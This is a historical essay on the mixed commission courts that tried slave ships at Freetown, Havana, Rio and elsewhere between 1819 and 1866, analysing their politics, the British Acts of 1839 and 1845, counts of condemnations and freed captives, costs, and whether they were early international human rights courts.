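A captain-general had good reasons to do nothing about the slave trade. Nelson cites the historian Robin Blackburn, who found that colonial officials depended more on money from within Cuba after 1824, and the island's elite favoured the trade. In 1842 slave traders paid for a petition to remove Jerónimo Valdés, the governor whom Palmerston had doubted. When Juan de la Pezuela issued decrees against the trade in the 1850s, the Cuban elite ostracised him, and they humiliated him when he left. They gave his successor, who was friendlier to the traders, a splendid welcome.

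Obeying the mixed court was easier for a governor than enforcing Spain's own laws against the slave trade, because he could blame Britain for the court's judgments. In late 1824 the Havana court condemned its first ship, the *Relampago*. The city council suggested that Captain-General Francisco Dionisio Vives suspend the sentence. He refused, but added that he might have listened if the case had involved only Spanish law. Macleay later explained that the government carried out the court's decrees while ignoring Spain's own laws, and so managed to "throw all the popular odium on the British Government and its Agents".

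Martinez found no open defiance of the courts' judgments in Cuba or Brazil, but the authorities often let people treat freed Africans as slaves. The Havana court freed one woman and apprenticed her to a family, who sent her to a sugar plantation. When she feared that her daughter, who was also legally free, would be sold, she hid the girl with friends, who took her to the British consulate. The authorities jailed the mother and the friends for not revealing where the girl was. Mother and daughter received certificates of freedom only after the British consul intervened.

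### Threats and a riot at Rio

In January 1839 the British commissioners at Rio reported that a proctor who had represented captors in several cases had given up the work. Someone had warned him that if he took another case he would be "waylaid and murdered". The captors were left without professional help.

The court seldom tried more than five ships a year, but British warships captured five between December 1838 and April 1839. On 20 April, officers were taking the captain of one of them, the *Ganges*, back to his ship after questioning. A crowd on the beach urged him to jump from the boat and threw stones at it to keep the marshals from recapturing him. The commissioners heard that he had escaped in a waiting carriage, which suggested that the escape was planned.

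Two more crew members nearly escaped the following Monday. By the commissioners' estimate, several hundred people surrounded the courthouse and interrupted the trial. The police and National Guard needed reinforcements, and the chief of police had to calm the crowd himself. The court suspended its work and moved the questioning of another crew to the naval arsenal, which witnesses could reach by water.

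The slave traders stood to gain from the riot, but they were not its only cause. A British guard aboard the *Ganges* had shot and killed João Soares de Bulhões, a Brazilian who was passing on a steamer and had nothing to do with slaving. The commissioners called the killing an accident that the traders had exploited. People in the Brazilian government cited it as proof of British contempt for Brazilians.

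Martinez thinks the threats did not seriously hamper the courts, because the local authorities protected them, if sometimes reluctantly. The trials did continue, but the riot persuaded the British commissioners that the court's position was untenable. They told Palmerston that it would be better to try slavers for piracy somewhere else. Britain moved many such trials to its own courts within a few years.

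### How Havana and Rio differed from Freetown

Freetown's colonial government supported its mixed courts, and British judges there often sat without a foreign colleague. Havana and Rio were slave-trading ports whose courts usually had judges from both countries. By Nelson's figures, the Rio court released 14 of 39 ships (36 per cent) and the Havana court released 7 of 55 (13 per cent). The Freetown courts had restored only 5 per cent of their ships by the end of 1841.

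Rio released many more ships than Havana. A likely reason is that Spain accepted an equipment clause in 1835 and Brazil never did, so the judges at Rio had more to disagree about. Local hostility does not explain the difference, since both cities were hostile. The courts also heard different cases, and the percentages are rough because there were so few ships.

The court at Rio was also slow. Between November 1833 and April 1838, its trials took an average of 135 days from the opening of proceedings to the freeing of the captives. The captives usually had to wait on board, partly because kidnappers might seize them ashore. In April 1838, those on the *Flor de Loanda* seemed healthy when they reached Rio, but 47 of them died over the next five weeks in port.

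Even so, the two courts gave Britain information from inside the main slave markets. During a trial, officials could read a trader's papers and question his crew, and Macleay obtained the *Firme*'s invoice this way. Nelson (2015), in *Foreign Policy and Slave Trade*, adds that information about the freed Africans let British representatives visit plantations in the Cuban interior. But some of Britain's informants were double agents, and relying on them could do more harm than good.

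The freed Africans also gave British diplomats specific cases to raise with the Cuban and Brazilian governments, and the disputes continued for decades. A judgment could also affect traders directly. After the Rio court condemned the Portuguese-flagged *Brilhante* as Brazilian in 1838, slave imports paused while traders considered what to do, though rumours that Britain was sending more warships may also have contributed.

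### The Act of 1839

By 1839 Britain had spent more than four years trying to get a stronger treaty from Portugal. According to Hansard's *Slave trade portugal*, Palmerston told the Commons that Britain had paid Portugal over £450,000 to abolish the slave trade, plus £300,000 to the owners of captured ships. Yet he claimed that Portuguese officials were making fortunes from the trade, and that ships under the Portuguese flag carried at least 100,000 Africans a year to Brazil and Cuba.

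The sources used here give Portugal's objections mainly in the words of British ministers, who had no reason to present them favorably. Portugal did not want to call slaving piracy, because its people would not accept the death penalty for it. It wanted a treaty that would expire, and it refused to let a mixed court supervise freed Africans on its territory, since its laws ruled out foreign interference. In a note that Viscount Melbourne, the prime minister, read to the Lords, Britain complained that Portugal also wanted to abolish the mixed courts and try its ships itself (Hansard, *Suppression of the slave trade*).

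France had obtained the right to judge its own ships in 1831, and Portugal asked why it should be treated differently. Palmerston answered that France no longer took part in the slave trade. The distinction was reasonable, but it made this right depend on whether Britain trusted the state in question.

Hansard's *Portuguese slave trade* shows that the Lords rejected Palmerston's first bill on 1 August 1839. The next day they asked the Crown to order the navy to stop the trade, especially under the Portuguese and Brazilian flags. Palmerston removed a passage in which he had asked Parliament to take sides in the dispute with Portugal, and a second bill became law on 24 August.

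The Act, printed in *Legislation on the slave trade*, let British officers seize Portuguese slavers on either side of the equator and take them to the High Court of Admiralty or a vice-admiralty court. Those courts were to treat the ships as if British subjects owned them. The Act also had an equipment list much like the one Portugal accepted three years later. Parliament had imposed seizures south of the equator, the condemnation of empty ships, and trial without a Portuguese judge, all of which Portugal had refused to accept.

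Ships that could not prove a right to any country's flag came under the same rules. Palmerston expected traders to throw away their papers once every flag had become dangerous. He argued that no government could complain about the seizure of a ship whose owner had hidden its nationality.

The Act also protected officers from lawsuits in British courts, where they could otherwise face ruinous claims. After Denman burned slave traders' storehouses at the Gallinas in 1840, one of the traders sued him for £180,000, and he did not win the case until 1848.

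Britain had two legal arguments. The first, a strong one, was that Portugal could lawfully supply slaves only to its own possessions, and it had had none in the Americas since Brazil became independent. The second was that Portugal had broken its treaties, so Britain could enforce them by any means necessary. This was much weaker, because the convention already set out how the two states would enforce it, through limited searches and joint courts. Portugal's breach gave Britain a claim against the Portuguese government, but it is hard to see how it gave British judges authority over Portuguese shipowners.

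The Duke of Wellington objected more broadly that the bill was "a breach of the law of nations", according to Hansard's report of the final debate, *Suppression of the slave trade*. He argued that an officer would have to stop and board a ship before he knew whether it was Portuguese, and might find that it was French, although Britain's treaty with France strictly limited such visits. Wellington also recalled that the greatest judge of the Admiralty court had held peacetime searches illegal, presumably meaning Sir William Scott in *Le Louis*. He thought it more honest to threaten Portugal with war, and expected its government to give way "by return of post".

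The Earl of Minto replied that officers already boarded French and Spanish ships to check whether they were really Portuguese, and that this would not change. His reply did not answer the complaint about Portugal's own ships. Wellington and seven other peers signed a protest against the bill, which they said authorised "measures and operations of war" against Portuguese subjects.

Palmerston knew that his legal case was debatable. He wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because several Portuguese colonies would be useful to Britain. Portugal called the Act "a flagrant violation of international law" but did not fight. For the next three years, British captors took Portuguese-flagged slave ships either to vice-admiralty courts under the Act or to mixed courts that judged the ships to be Spanish or Brazilian.

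Portugal signed a new treaty in 1842 that widened powers of search and created new mixed courts. It then began to enforce its own ban more seriously. Its navy seized more slavers off Africa, and its colonial courts condemned ships caught in coastal waters, where the mixed courts had no jurisdiction. In 1847 a Portuguese prosecutor appealed to Lisbon against an acquittal. Few ships came before the new mixed courts, partly because traders now avoided the Portuguese flag.

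### Brazil lets the treaty expire

The Anglo-Brazilian courts closed in 1845 because their treaty expired fifteen years after Brazil's ban of March 1830. (Nelson gives the expiry as 1844, but the fifteen-year term supports Martinez's date of 13 March 1845.) Brazil refused to renew the treaty and said it would suppress the trade under its own laws. The courts had six more months to finish pending cases.

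Britain accepted that the courts had to close, but argued that it could still seize Brazilian slave ships because the 1826 convention's article on piracy had no expiry date. In August 1845 Parliament passed an act that sent these ships to British admiralty courts. It became known as the Aberdeen Act, after the foreign secretary, the Earl of Aberdeen.

But the slave trade was not piracy under the general law of nations, as Scott had held in 1817. Brazil could fairly say that it had promised to punish its own subjects as pirates and had not invited Britain to do so. The British reading also oddly gave Britain more power over Brazilian ships after the search treaty expired than it had under the treaty, when it had to share the decision with a Brazilian judge.

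Members of Brazil's parliament objected that the Act violated Brazilian law. They included Antônio Paulino Limpo de Abreu, a minister with abolitionist sympathies, so not all of them supported the slave trade. A former slave-ship doctor told the British Parliament in 1848 that Brazilians saw the campaign either as "wild and impracticable" or as an attempt to hold back their country's growing prosperity.

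Trials in the vice-admiralty courts increased sharply. The court on the Atlantic island of St Helena heard 33 cases in the first half of 1848, 19 involving Brazilian ships and 14 involving ships without papers. Yet Brazil's slave imports rose in the late 1840s, partly because Britain removed its tariffs on Brazilian sugar. Imports fell only after British warships attacked slavers in Brazilian harbours in 1850 and Brazil began enforcing a new law on shore.

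### Did force rescue the treaties?

The two Acts support the view that the courts had depended on British power all along. Nelson quotes the historian Lauren Benton's argument that by mid-century the mixed commissions "functioned more like arms of British Imperial authority", though Nelson thinks Havana and Rio were exceptions. Similarly, according to the summary of Brito's book on the Brazilian treaty in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The gradual suppression of the slave trade in the 19th century* (2024), Britain kept trying to widen the legal use of force, and Brazil kept contesting the treaty's limits.

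Britain was more careful with stronger countries than with Portugal and Brazil, which could not risk a war with it. When the United States protested about searches in 1841, Britain ordered its officers to be more deferential to American ships. France ended its right-of-search agreement in 1845, the same year that Brazil's expired, and Britain accepted a French promise to station warships off the African coast instead. Few slavers still used the French flag, but many used the American one, and Britain passed no Act to seize American ships.

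Martinez concludes instead that force and law "both were necessary". The treaties influenced how Britain used its power. Ministers based both Acts on promises from Portugal and Brazil, and had no similar promise from the United States. A treaty also brought benefits that seizures could not, since Portugal's own navy and prosecutors became more active after 1842.

Force brought Portugal back to joint courts and made it accept stricter rules, but with Brazil it replaced the treaty system, and no mixed court ever tried a Brazilian ship again. A seat on the court gave the weaker partner little protection in either case. Portugal and Brazil could appoint a judge to vote against Britain, but when they refused the terms Britain wanted, Parliament could send their ships to a court where they had no judge.

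## Counting what the courts did and judging its effect

The mixed courts heard a little over 600 cases between 1819 and 1866. Martinez counted the outcomes in the database of slave voyages, and the rates below are based on her figures.

| Seat | Ships condemned | Ships released | Total | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 | 513 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 55 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 39 | 64% |
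| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 11 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| All five | 567 | 56 | 623 | 91% |

The courts heard more than 600 cases, which some accounts mistakenly give as the number of ships condemned. Freetown heard 82 per cent of the cases, so the overall condemnation rate mostly reflects what happened there. The other four seats condemned 83 of 110 ships, or 75 per cent.

Luanda and Cape Town both applied the Portuguese treaty of 1842, which was the hardest on owners. The court at Luanda, a Portuguese port, released six of its eleven ships, while the court at Cape Town, a British port, condemned all five of its ships. If the ten condemnations had fallen at random among the sixteen ships, the chance that all five Cape Town ships would be condemned was only about 6 per cent. A court's location therefore probably mattered, although the ships may also have differed.

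The Dutch courts hardly affect the totals. The court at Freetown had tried 21 ships by 1845. Bethell dates the end of the Dutch slave trade to the late 1820s and says only one Dutch ship, the barque *Jane* in 1862, arrived at Freetown after 1829. The court in Suriname apparently tried only one ship, in 1823, though Martinez gives no figures for it.

### Why the counts differ

Her Majesty's Commissioners at Freetown reported 528 prosecutions up to the end of 1845, of which 501 ended in condemnation and 27 in withdrawal, dismissal or restoration. The total is 15 more than Martinez found for the court's whole existence, but the share condemned, 95 per cent, is almost the same.

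One possible reason is that a ship could come to trial more than once. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839* lists 62 cases but only 61 ships, because the Anglo-Spanish court restored the schooner *Merced* to its owners and later condemned it. Traders also bought back condemned ships, and two of the ships before the mixed courts in 1845 had already been condemned at Freetown. The 567 condemnations therefore removed fewer than 567 ships from the trade.

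The officials also made mistakes. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840* gives 29 restorations since 1819, but the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841* gives 22, although a running total cannot fall. The lower figure fits better with the total of 27 reported in 1845, which included two dismissals from that year. But the courts dealt with 29 ships in 1840 and 22 in 1841, so in either year a clerk may have copied the number of ships by mistake. The choice between the two figures matters little, because it changes the restoration rate only from about 5 to about 7 per cent.

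Martinez also cites Bethell's totals of 50 cases at Havana and 44 at Rio, where the database has 55 and 39. Both pairs add up to 94, so the sources may disagree only about which court heard five of the cases. At Luanda, Bethell found that captors brought in fifteen ships in 1844 and 1845 alone, four more than the database has verdicts for.

*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) also gives 567 condemnations, but it draws on the same database, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

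### How many people the courts freed

Martinez gives a different figure from Domingues da Silva and colleagues for how many people the courts declared free. She took her figures for Havana and Rio from Bethell.

| Seat | Martinez | Domingues da Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Freetown | about 65,000 | 66,600 |
| Havana | about 10,000 | 12,200 |
| Rio de Janeiro | about 3,000 | 5,800 |
| Luanda | not given | 137 |
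| Total | about 78,000 | 84,700 |

Counts based on the court registers are lower, and Domingues da Silva and colleagues give two reasons for the difference at Freetown and Havana. Some people died soon after landing, before a clerk had described them. Several thousand others had left the slave ship before it reached the court, which declared them free in their absence. These reasons do not explain the difference at Rio, where Domingues da Silva and colleagues' figure is nearly double Bethell's.

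The same distinction lies behind the Freetown totals for 1841, when the courts had emancipated 59,837 people since 1819 but registered only 52,177. The first number looks reliable, because it agrees with the earlier reports once two obvious slips are corrected. The 1839 report gives a total of 8,811, which has clearly lost a leading 5. Adding the 720 people freed in 1840 and the 306 freed in 1841 to 58,811 gives exactly 59,837. (The total in the 1840 report is 59,351, which should be 59,531.)

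Nearly all of the 7,660 people missing from the register were already missing by the end of 1839. In that year the courts freed 3,283 people and registered 2,795, leaving 488 unregistered. Of these, 413 had earlier gone ashore at Nassau in the Bahamas or in Honduras, and 25 had died after the judgment. But 1839 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the 7,660, and deaths may make up a much larger share of those missing from earlier years.

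Being declared free meant different things in different places. Domingues da Silva and colleagues argue that people freed at Havana were in one respect worse off than slaves, because they had no right to buy their freedom. Of the 10,799 who landed there, Spanish governors later released just over 2,000 from compulsory labour, and Britain took about 4,000 to its colonies. None of the others gained their liberty before 1870. In Brazil, people whom captors had brought in after the slave-trade law of 1831 served with no fixed end date, some until 1864.

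Freed people had more options in Freetown, where by 1820 most adults went directly to villages where they could farm, trade or look for paid work. Fewer than 8 per cent of the freed population were apprentices, almost all of them children. But between 1842 and 1863 Britain sent more than 30,000 people from Freetown, St Helena and Rio to its West Indian sugar colonies. Domingues da Silva and colleagues consider all of those journeys involuntary. In *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange*, Richards (2020) links the risk of re-enslavement to a conflict between the courts' jurisdiction and that of the states where freed people lived.

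### What share of the trade reached a court

On average, 18.8 per cent of each year's known slaving voyages from 1830 to 1845 ended in a mixed court. The highest share was 39 per cent, for ships that set out in 1835. Martinez warns that these percentages are probably too high, because the database overrepresents ships that were taken to court.

The size of the error depends on how many voyages are missing. If the database contains every ship the courts tried, the true share is the share among known voyages multiplied by the database's coverage. Martinez says the database covers more than 80 per cent of all transatlantic slaving voyages over four centuries, and a larger proportion of the later ones. At 80 per cent coverage, the average would fall from 18.8 to about 15 per cent, and the peak from 39 to about 31 per cent. The courts would still have dealt with a substantial part of the trade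 in those years.

Martinez describes her figures as consistent with the historian David Eltis's estimate that captors intercepted and courts condemned one slave ship in five. But his estimate includes ships condemned in national courts, while her percentages cover only the mixed courts. The two therefore agree less closely than they appear to, which is another reason to prefer a figure somewhat below hers.

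The courts' share was much smaller over the whole period after 1807. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that about 9,000 voyages carried or tried to carry captives to the Americas, and that all navies together stopped fewer than a quarter of them. The mixed courts condemned 567 ships, about 6 per cent of the 9,000.

The mixed courts' share of the people was even smaller than their share of the ships, because only one intercepted ship in three had captives aboard. Some 2.8 million captives landed in the Americas after 1807. All the captors and courts together diverted about 6 per cent of those carried from Africa. The mixed courts freed roughly half of these, or about 3 per cent of everyone carried from Africa.

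These percentages include years when much of the trade was still legal. Domingues da Silva and colleagues say that leaving out the legal trade would double the proportion of captives the navies intercepted. On that basis, the mixed courts freed perhaps 6 per cent of the people traders shipped illegally.

### Prices and insurance

A court could also affect voyages it never judged, by raising the cost of the trade. Martinez reports that slave prices rose significantly during the campaign. Witnesses before Parliament said that insurance had become more expensive and was sometimes impossible to get, and that some policies excluded ships seized under the treaties.

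A simple calculation shows how much the risk of capture might add to prices. If a trader loses a proportion *p* of his voyages, each successful voyage has to pay for 1/(1 − *p*) voyages. Losing 15 per cent would raise the income he needed from each successful voyage by about 18 per cent, and losing 39 per cent would raise it by about 64 per cent. This ignores storms, disease and anything the trader recovered from a captured ship, but it suggests that the courts affected traders much like a moderate tax, and a much heavier one in the worst year.

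The British commissioner Macleay calculated from the *Firme*'s invoice that captors would have had to take more than two ships in three to stop the trade. If he was right, neither level would have been enough. But he had studied only one voyage, and profits presumably varied a good deal.

Higher prices are also ambiguous evidence. Capturing slave ships makes captives scarcer, so it should raise prices and reduce imports. Growing demand from planters also raises prices, but it increases imports. The trade was growing in the late 1830s, when the courts were busiest, so demand must explain at least part of the rise in prices then. In Cuba in the later 1840s, prices were high and imports were falling, as they should if enforcement is working, but by then the authorities in Cuba were doing much of the enforcing.

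### The witnesses of 1848 to 1850

Between 1848 and 1850, committees of both Houses of Parliament questioned dozens of witnesses about whether Britain should continue the campaign. One group of politicians wanted to withdraw the navy's Africa squadron, and even to leave the treaties. Some in this group were abolitionists who opposed military force because of their Quaker beliefs. Other politicians wanted Britain to do more.

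William Smith, who had helped try the *Maria da Gloria* at Freetown, told the Commons committee that the system was "a failure". He expected every such system to fail "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply". His opinion deserves weight because he had little reason to belittle a court on which he had served. But he had stopped being a judge there in 1835, the year Spain agreed that courts could condemn slave ships with no slaves aboard, so he had not seen the system under its stronger rules. He still wanted Britain to act against the trade, through treaties with African chiefs to encourage lawful commerce and some warships to enforce them.

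Commodore Charles Hotham, who had commanded the squadron from 1846 to 1849, knew of no way to suppress the trade. He proposed a treaty allowing Brazil to continue it for a fixed number of years. Hotham admitted that he had known nothing about Africa when he took command, and said he had never consulted his officers. His failure may therefore reflect his methods as much as the policy. Brazil's demand for captives was also rising during his command.

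Captain Edward Butterfield was far more positive. Between 1840 and 1842 he had captured forty ships, and Portuguese merchants told him this was at least three-fifths of the slave ships trying to leave his part of the coast. The captives on the last ship he took had spent fourteen months in the dealers' barracoons, enclosures for holding people for sale, because no slave ship could get out. He had also boarded a lawful merchant ship carrying slave traders and their families, who were returning to Rio because the traders no longer found the business profitable.

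The merchants' estimate was hearsay, but the Freetown report for 1841 supports Butterfield's general account. One of his ships, the *Brisk*, captured four slavers in five weeks that year and drove a fifth ashore. The port of Ambriz, south of the equator, had reportedly been sending out about 1,000 captives a month, but between October 1840 and April 1841 it sent out only one cargo, of 127. The navy and the British courts deserve most of the credit, however, since many of Butterfield's captures went to the vice-admiralty court at St Helena rather than to a mixed commission.

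Commander Henry Matson said that the trade on the west coast had fallen greatly after the Spanish treaty of 1835. When members doubted him, he answered, "I was on the coast during the whole of that time". An officer could see that fewer slavers were calling at the places he patrolled without knowing whether they had gone elsewhere. Domingues da Silva and colleagues find that traders increasingly found conditions easier south of the equator, where the British squadron did not match its northern counterpart until the end of the 1830s. The trade could therefore have declined on Matson's part of the coast while growing overall.

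Captain Christopher Wyvill reported that the slave trade on the east coast of Africa fell sharply between 1844 and 1846. He attributed the fall to a treaty with local chiefs, the new treaty with Portugal and the presence of British warships. His evidence, like Butterfield's, makes it hard to separate the courts' effect from other causes.

Palmerston, who was foreign secretary again, testified that without the campaign the trade would have "increased in a vast proportion". He thought cheap slaves would have allowed Brazil to cultivate huge areas of new land. He also estimated that ships captured empty over ten years might otherwise have carried about 190,000 people. At 400 people a ship, that implies 475 ships. The mixed courts condemned at least 225 empty ships in their entire history, so a large part of Palmerston's total must have come from the vice-admiralty courts, which he included.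 His estimate also measures lost carrying capacity, which isn't the same as the number of people saved from slavery.

Some witnesses argued that fear of capture made traders pack captives more tightly. Denman agreed the campaign had made the trade crueller and Palmerston denied it, but both thought the lives saved from slavery outweighed any such harm.

In March 1850 the Commons voted 232 to 154 against a motion to release Britain from its slave-trade treaties and withdraw its warships from the African coast. The campaign still had clear but limited support, since the motion would have passed if 40 members of the majority had voted the other way. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the mixed courts, because the motion covered the treaties and the squadron together, and by then most cases went to British courts.

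### What it cost

One member of the Commons committee asked Palmerston whether humanity alone was a legitimate reason to spend the country's resources. Palmerston called it a "moral duty". Martinez cites an estimate by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year from 1807 to 1867.

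That figure covers far more than the courts. It includes diplomacy, naval patrols and legal expenses, the money Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery in its colonies, and the income it lost by giving up the slave trade and related business. Martinez also reports an estimate of direct spending on suppression alone, which between 1816 and 1862 roughly equalled the total profit Britain had made from the trade between 1761 and 1807. In the 1840s, between a sixth and a quarter of the Royal Navy's ships took part in the patrols.

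The courts were cheap by comparison. At the original salaries, Britain paid its judge, arbitrator and registrar at Freetown a total of £6,000 a year. At that rate, it would have paid £159,000 from the middle of 1819 to the end of 1845, or about £2.50 for each of the 64,625 people the Freetown courts had freed by then. Even the lowest bounty Britain paid captors, £5 for each freed person, was about twice that. The salary estimate leaves out pensions, allowances, running costs and the partner governments' officials, but it also ignores Britain's slight salary cuts in the early 1830s and its adjustments for time away from duty.

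### How the trade to Brazil ended

Brazil was the larger of the two remaining markets, and its imports of enslaved people collapsed only five years after the mixed courts there closed. The end of British tariffs on Brazilian sugar is a better explanation for the rise in imports in the late 1840s than the closure of the courts. It made slave labour more valuable to planters, and captures at sea could not offset that, whichever court judged the ships. The closure can't explain the rise, because British officers could still seize Brazilian ships under the Act of 1845.

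In 1850 and 1851, a few British warships attacked slavers in Brazilian waters and harbours, and one exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil passed a new law against the trade in September 1850 and began to police landings and sales. Imports of enslaved people fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851, and to none in 1853.

The *Mary E. Smith*, one of the last slavers to reach Brazil, sailed in 1855 after being illegally fitted out in Boston. It got past every patrol on the way across the Atlantic, which would once have been enough to make the voyage a success. But it could not find anywhere to land its 400 captives, and its food and water were running out when a Brazilian warship captured it.

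The naval attacks were the immediate pressure on Brazil to act, but Martinez also points to growing popular opposition to the trade within Brazil. She thinks the government could save face only by ending the trade itself. If she is right, force affected the timing, and the change in opinion helped make the new law effective. Brazilian officials had ignored an earlier ban for almost twenty years, so a law passed only to satisfy Britain might well have failed too.

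### How the trade to Cuba ended

Cuba's slave imports fell earlier and then recovered. In the 1840s a new captain-general began to enforce the ban, and the open slave markets in Havana closed. Spain introduced stricter punishments in 1845. In January 1847 the British commissioners at Havana reported no arrivals or departures of slave ships. But in the mid-1850s sugar prices rose, the authorities relaxed enforcement, and the trade increased again, mostly in ships flying an American flag or no flag.

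Britain did not repeat in Cuba what it had done in Brazil, because the United States objected strongly to British searches and British ministers did not want to give the Americans an excuse to annex the island. By 1860 Britain was doing very little to stop the Cuban trade. The Anglo-Spanish courts still existed, but few ships came before them.

The American Civil War led the United States to accept searches and mixed courts in 1862. Abraham Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from helping the Confederacy, and it considered ending the slave trade a moral issue. William Seward, the secretary of state, asked only that the proposal seem to come from the United States, and the British agreed to exchange letters that gave this impression. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

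The Anglo-American courts never heard a case. Martinez regards this as a success, because slavers stopped using the American flag once the treaty was in force. She believes the treaty took away the last safe flag and persuaded the Cuban authorities that the trade was ending, so they enforced the law more actively. She concludes that American participation was probably sufficient to end the Cuban trade, though Brazil's experience shows it was not always necessary.

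"Sufficient" is probably too strong, because several other things changed at about the same time. Sugar prices and the value of slaves fell, attitudes in Cuba shifted, and people began to doubt that slavery itself would last. Martinez lists these causes herself, and nobody can observe what the treaty would have done without them. The last transatlantic slaver brought in with captives aboard was the *Haydee*, which was taken to St Helena in August 1863, and the traffic was effectively over by 1867.

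Falling demand for slaves does not explain the whole decline either. Eltis, whose economic research Martinez relies on, concluded that the market for African captives was suppressed rather than fading away. The slave trade's recovery in Cuba during the 1850s supports him, since traders returned as soon as sugar prices rose and enforcement weakened.

### Separating the courts from the rest of the campaign

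According to Domingues da Silva and colleagues, 180,969 Africans became free after captures, raids and shipwrecks. The mixed courts freed 84,700 of them (47 per cent), and British admiralty courts freed 75,600 (42 per cent). American courts freed another 6,346, and courts in other countries about 8,000.

The British courts became more important after the Act of 1839. At Freetown in 1845, the British vice-admiralty court freed 2,032 people, and the mixed courts freed 1,189. The 2,032 were the survivors of 2,829 captives on four ships; more than a quarter had died between capture and judgment. That same year, a slave-trading steamship escaped from the River Congo with 1,700 captives aboard, more than the Freetown mixed courts freed all year.

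The navy also acted against the trade without the courts. After Denman and the local chief burned the slave traders' storehouses at the Gallinas in 1840, the trade there fell steeply, and traders in Cuba took the news as a serious threat. The Freetown commissioners listed the destruction of such depots, along with the blockade of slaving ports, among the reasons captors found fewer captives in 1841. But the Earl of Aberdeen then circulated a legal opinion that the raids were unlawful, and the trade resumed. The navy began raiding again in 1848, when the government's lawyers accepted raids where the local chief had agreed by treaty.

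Dividing the credit between the navy and the mixed courts makes little sense for the years before 1839. Warships brought in almost all of the courts' cases, and the treaties that set up the courts also gave those warships the right to stop Spanish and Portuguese ships in peacetime.

It is more useful to compare the mixed courts with the courts of the slavers' own countries, where Britain had once been willing to send captured ships. In 1828 a Spanish admiralty court in Havana acquitted a slaver, and Martinez notes that these national courts often failed to condemn ships that were obviously in the trade. The mixed court in Havana condemned 87 per cent of the ships it tried. The two courts heard different cases, but the difference suggests that having a British judge, and sometimes a British arbitrator, made condemnation much more likely.

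This advantage applied only at sea. Nelson says scholars have generally seen the mixed courts as an important forerunner of effective abolition, but not as a deterrent to traders. That fairly describes Brazil and Cuba until their governments acted, although it may give too little weight to the costs that captures added. It also leaves open whether decades of treaties and trials helped to change opinion in those countries. Martinez thinks international pressure was partly responsible for the change, but accepts that its effect is hard to separate from other social and economic causes.

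The American treaty is the best evidence that the system could deter traders without trying them, but the joint courts may not have been what deterred them. Slavers had also largely given up the French flag after 1831, even though captured French ships went before French judges rather than joint courts. In both cases, traders may have been reacting more to the prospect of a search than to who would judge them.

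## Whether these were international courts

Martinez calls the mixed courts the first international human rights courts, because they had judges from different countries, sat permanently, applied international law and had a humanitarian purpose. Lawyers usually date such courts to the years after the Second World War, more than a century later. Stanford Law School, where she was a professor, promoted a discussion of her 2012 book on the subject by saying that it shatters the popular account of where human rights law came from. The historians Seymour Drescher and Paul Finkelman call the courts "harbingers rather than originators" and think they had little effect on later legal theory.

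### How well the description fits

The treaties gave every court judges from two states, but the seats were often empty. British officials tried about three-quarters of the Anglo-Brazilian cases at Freetown without a Brazilian judge. The court was still legally international, because Brazil had agreed that it could sit with a seat vacant. But to shipowners in these cases, the bench looked much like that of a British vice-admiralty court.

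Martinez's description of the courts as permanent is better supported. The governments created the courts before the disputes arose and kept salaried officials on them even in years when few cases came in.

The courts also took treaty law seriously. Edward Fitzgerald, the first British arbitrator at Freetown, wrote in the case of the *Sinceridade* that they could free Africans "only so far as the Treaties will admit". British officials sitting alone returned the *Maria da Gloria* to its owner because a treaty required it. That decision is hard to reconcile with Lauren Benton's view of the commissions as arms of British imperial authority, although her view fits much else about Freetown.

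The treaties had a clear humanitarian purpose, to stop the slave trade, but that purpose is less clear in the courts' own instructions. The regulations attached to the Portuguese convention required the commissioners to decide whether a navy had detained a ship lawfully, not whether anyone aboard had a right to be free.

Martinez does not list independence among her criteria. Most lawyers today would include it, and judges who took instructions from their foreign ministries would not qualify as independent.

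### Who had rights in these courts

The mixed courts had jurisdiction *in rem*, meaning over a thing. Their judgments settled who would have the ship. The judges could not punish a sailor or rule that Spain had broken its treaty. By contrast, a person can bring a claim against a state in a modern human rights court, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes.

The mixed courts came closest to judging a state when they awarded damages against a captor, because his government had to pay if he did not. These damages went to the shipowner, so a slave trader could hold a foreign navy to account before an international court, but the people he had bought could not. Benton has observed that, so far as the history of abolition was about rights, it centred on property rights.

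Haslam's article, *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, shows how this affected the captives on the *Perpetuo Defensor*. In April 1826 Commodore Bullen seized this Brazilian ship south of the equator, where the treaty did not allow it. The traders had illegally loaded 473 captives north of the equator, and 49 had died before the capture. Bullen argued that he could detain the ship because one captive, Cacow, claimed to be a British subject. The court could not try the ship on that ground, and Cacow died soon after reaching Freetown. Bullen then offered to give everything back, but the ship's master refused because he wanted damages as well.

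The captives waited in quarantine on two ships until the end of June. There were two applications on their behalf for habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. On 4 July the colony's chief justice refused the second, with the mixed court's British judge present. The next day the acting governor landed the captives from one ship without the court's permission. On 6 July the master of the other ship let the remaining 88 ashore because he feared they would kill him and his crew.

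The court still ruled for the owner in September. It awarded him damages, and compensation for 364 lost slaves if the British and Brazilian governments agreed that the treaty required it. That December, George Canning, the foreign secretary, told the commissioners that if events made it impossible to return captives from an unlawfully captured ship, they should put the captives under the colonial government's care but not declare them free.

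Haslam concludes that the courts' power to free people came from lawful seizures rather than from any right the captives had, but she recognises that some commissioners tried hard to avoid sending people back. The record is consistent with both points. On the *Perpetuo Defensor*, as on the *Activo*, the captives stayed free because they resisted and a governor helped them, and the court had no legal ground to do the same.

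### Alston, Moyn and the meaning of a human right

The legal scholar Philip Alston questioned Martinez's account in *Does the Past Matter?*, a long review of her book. Martinez answered him and the historian Samuel Moyn in *Human Rights and History* (2013).

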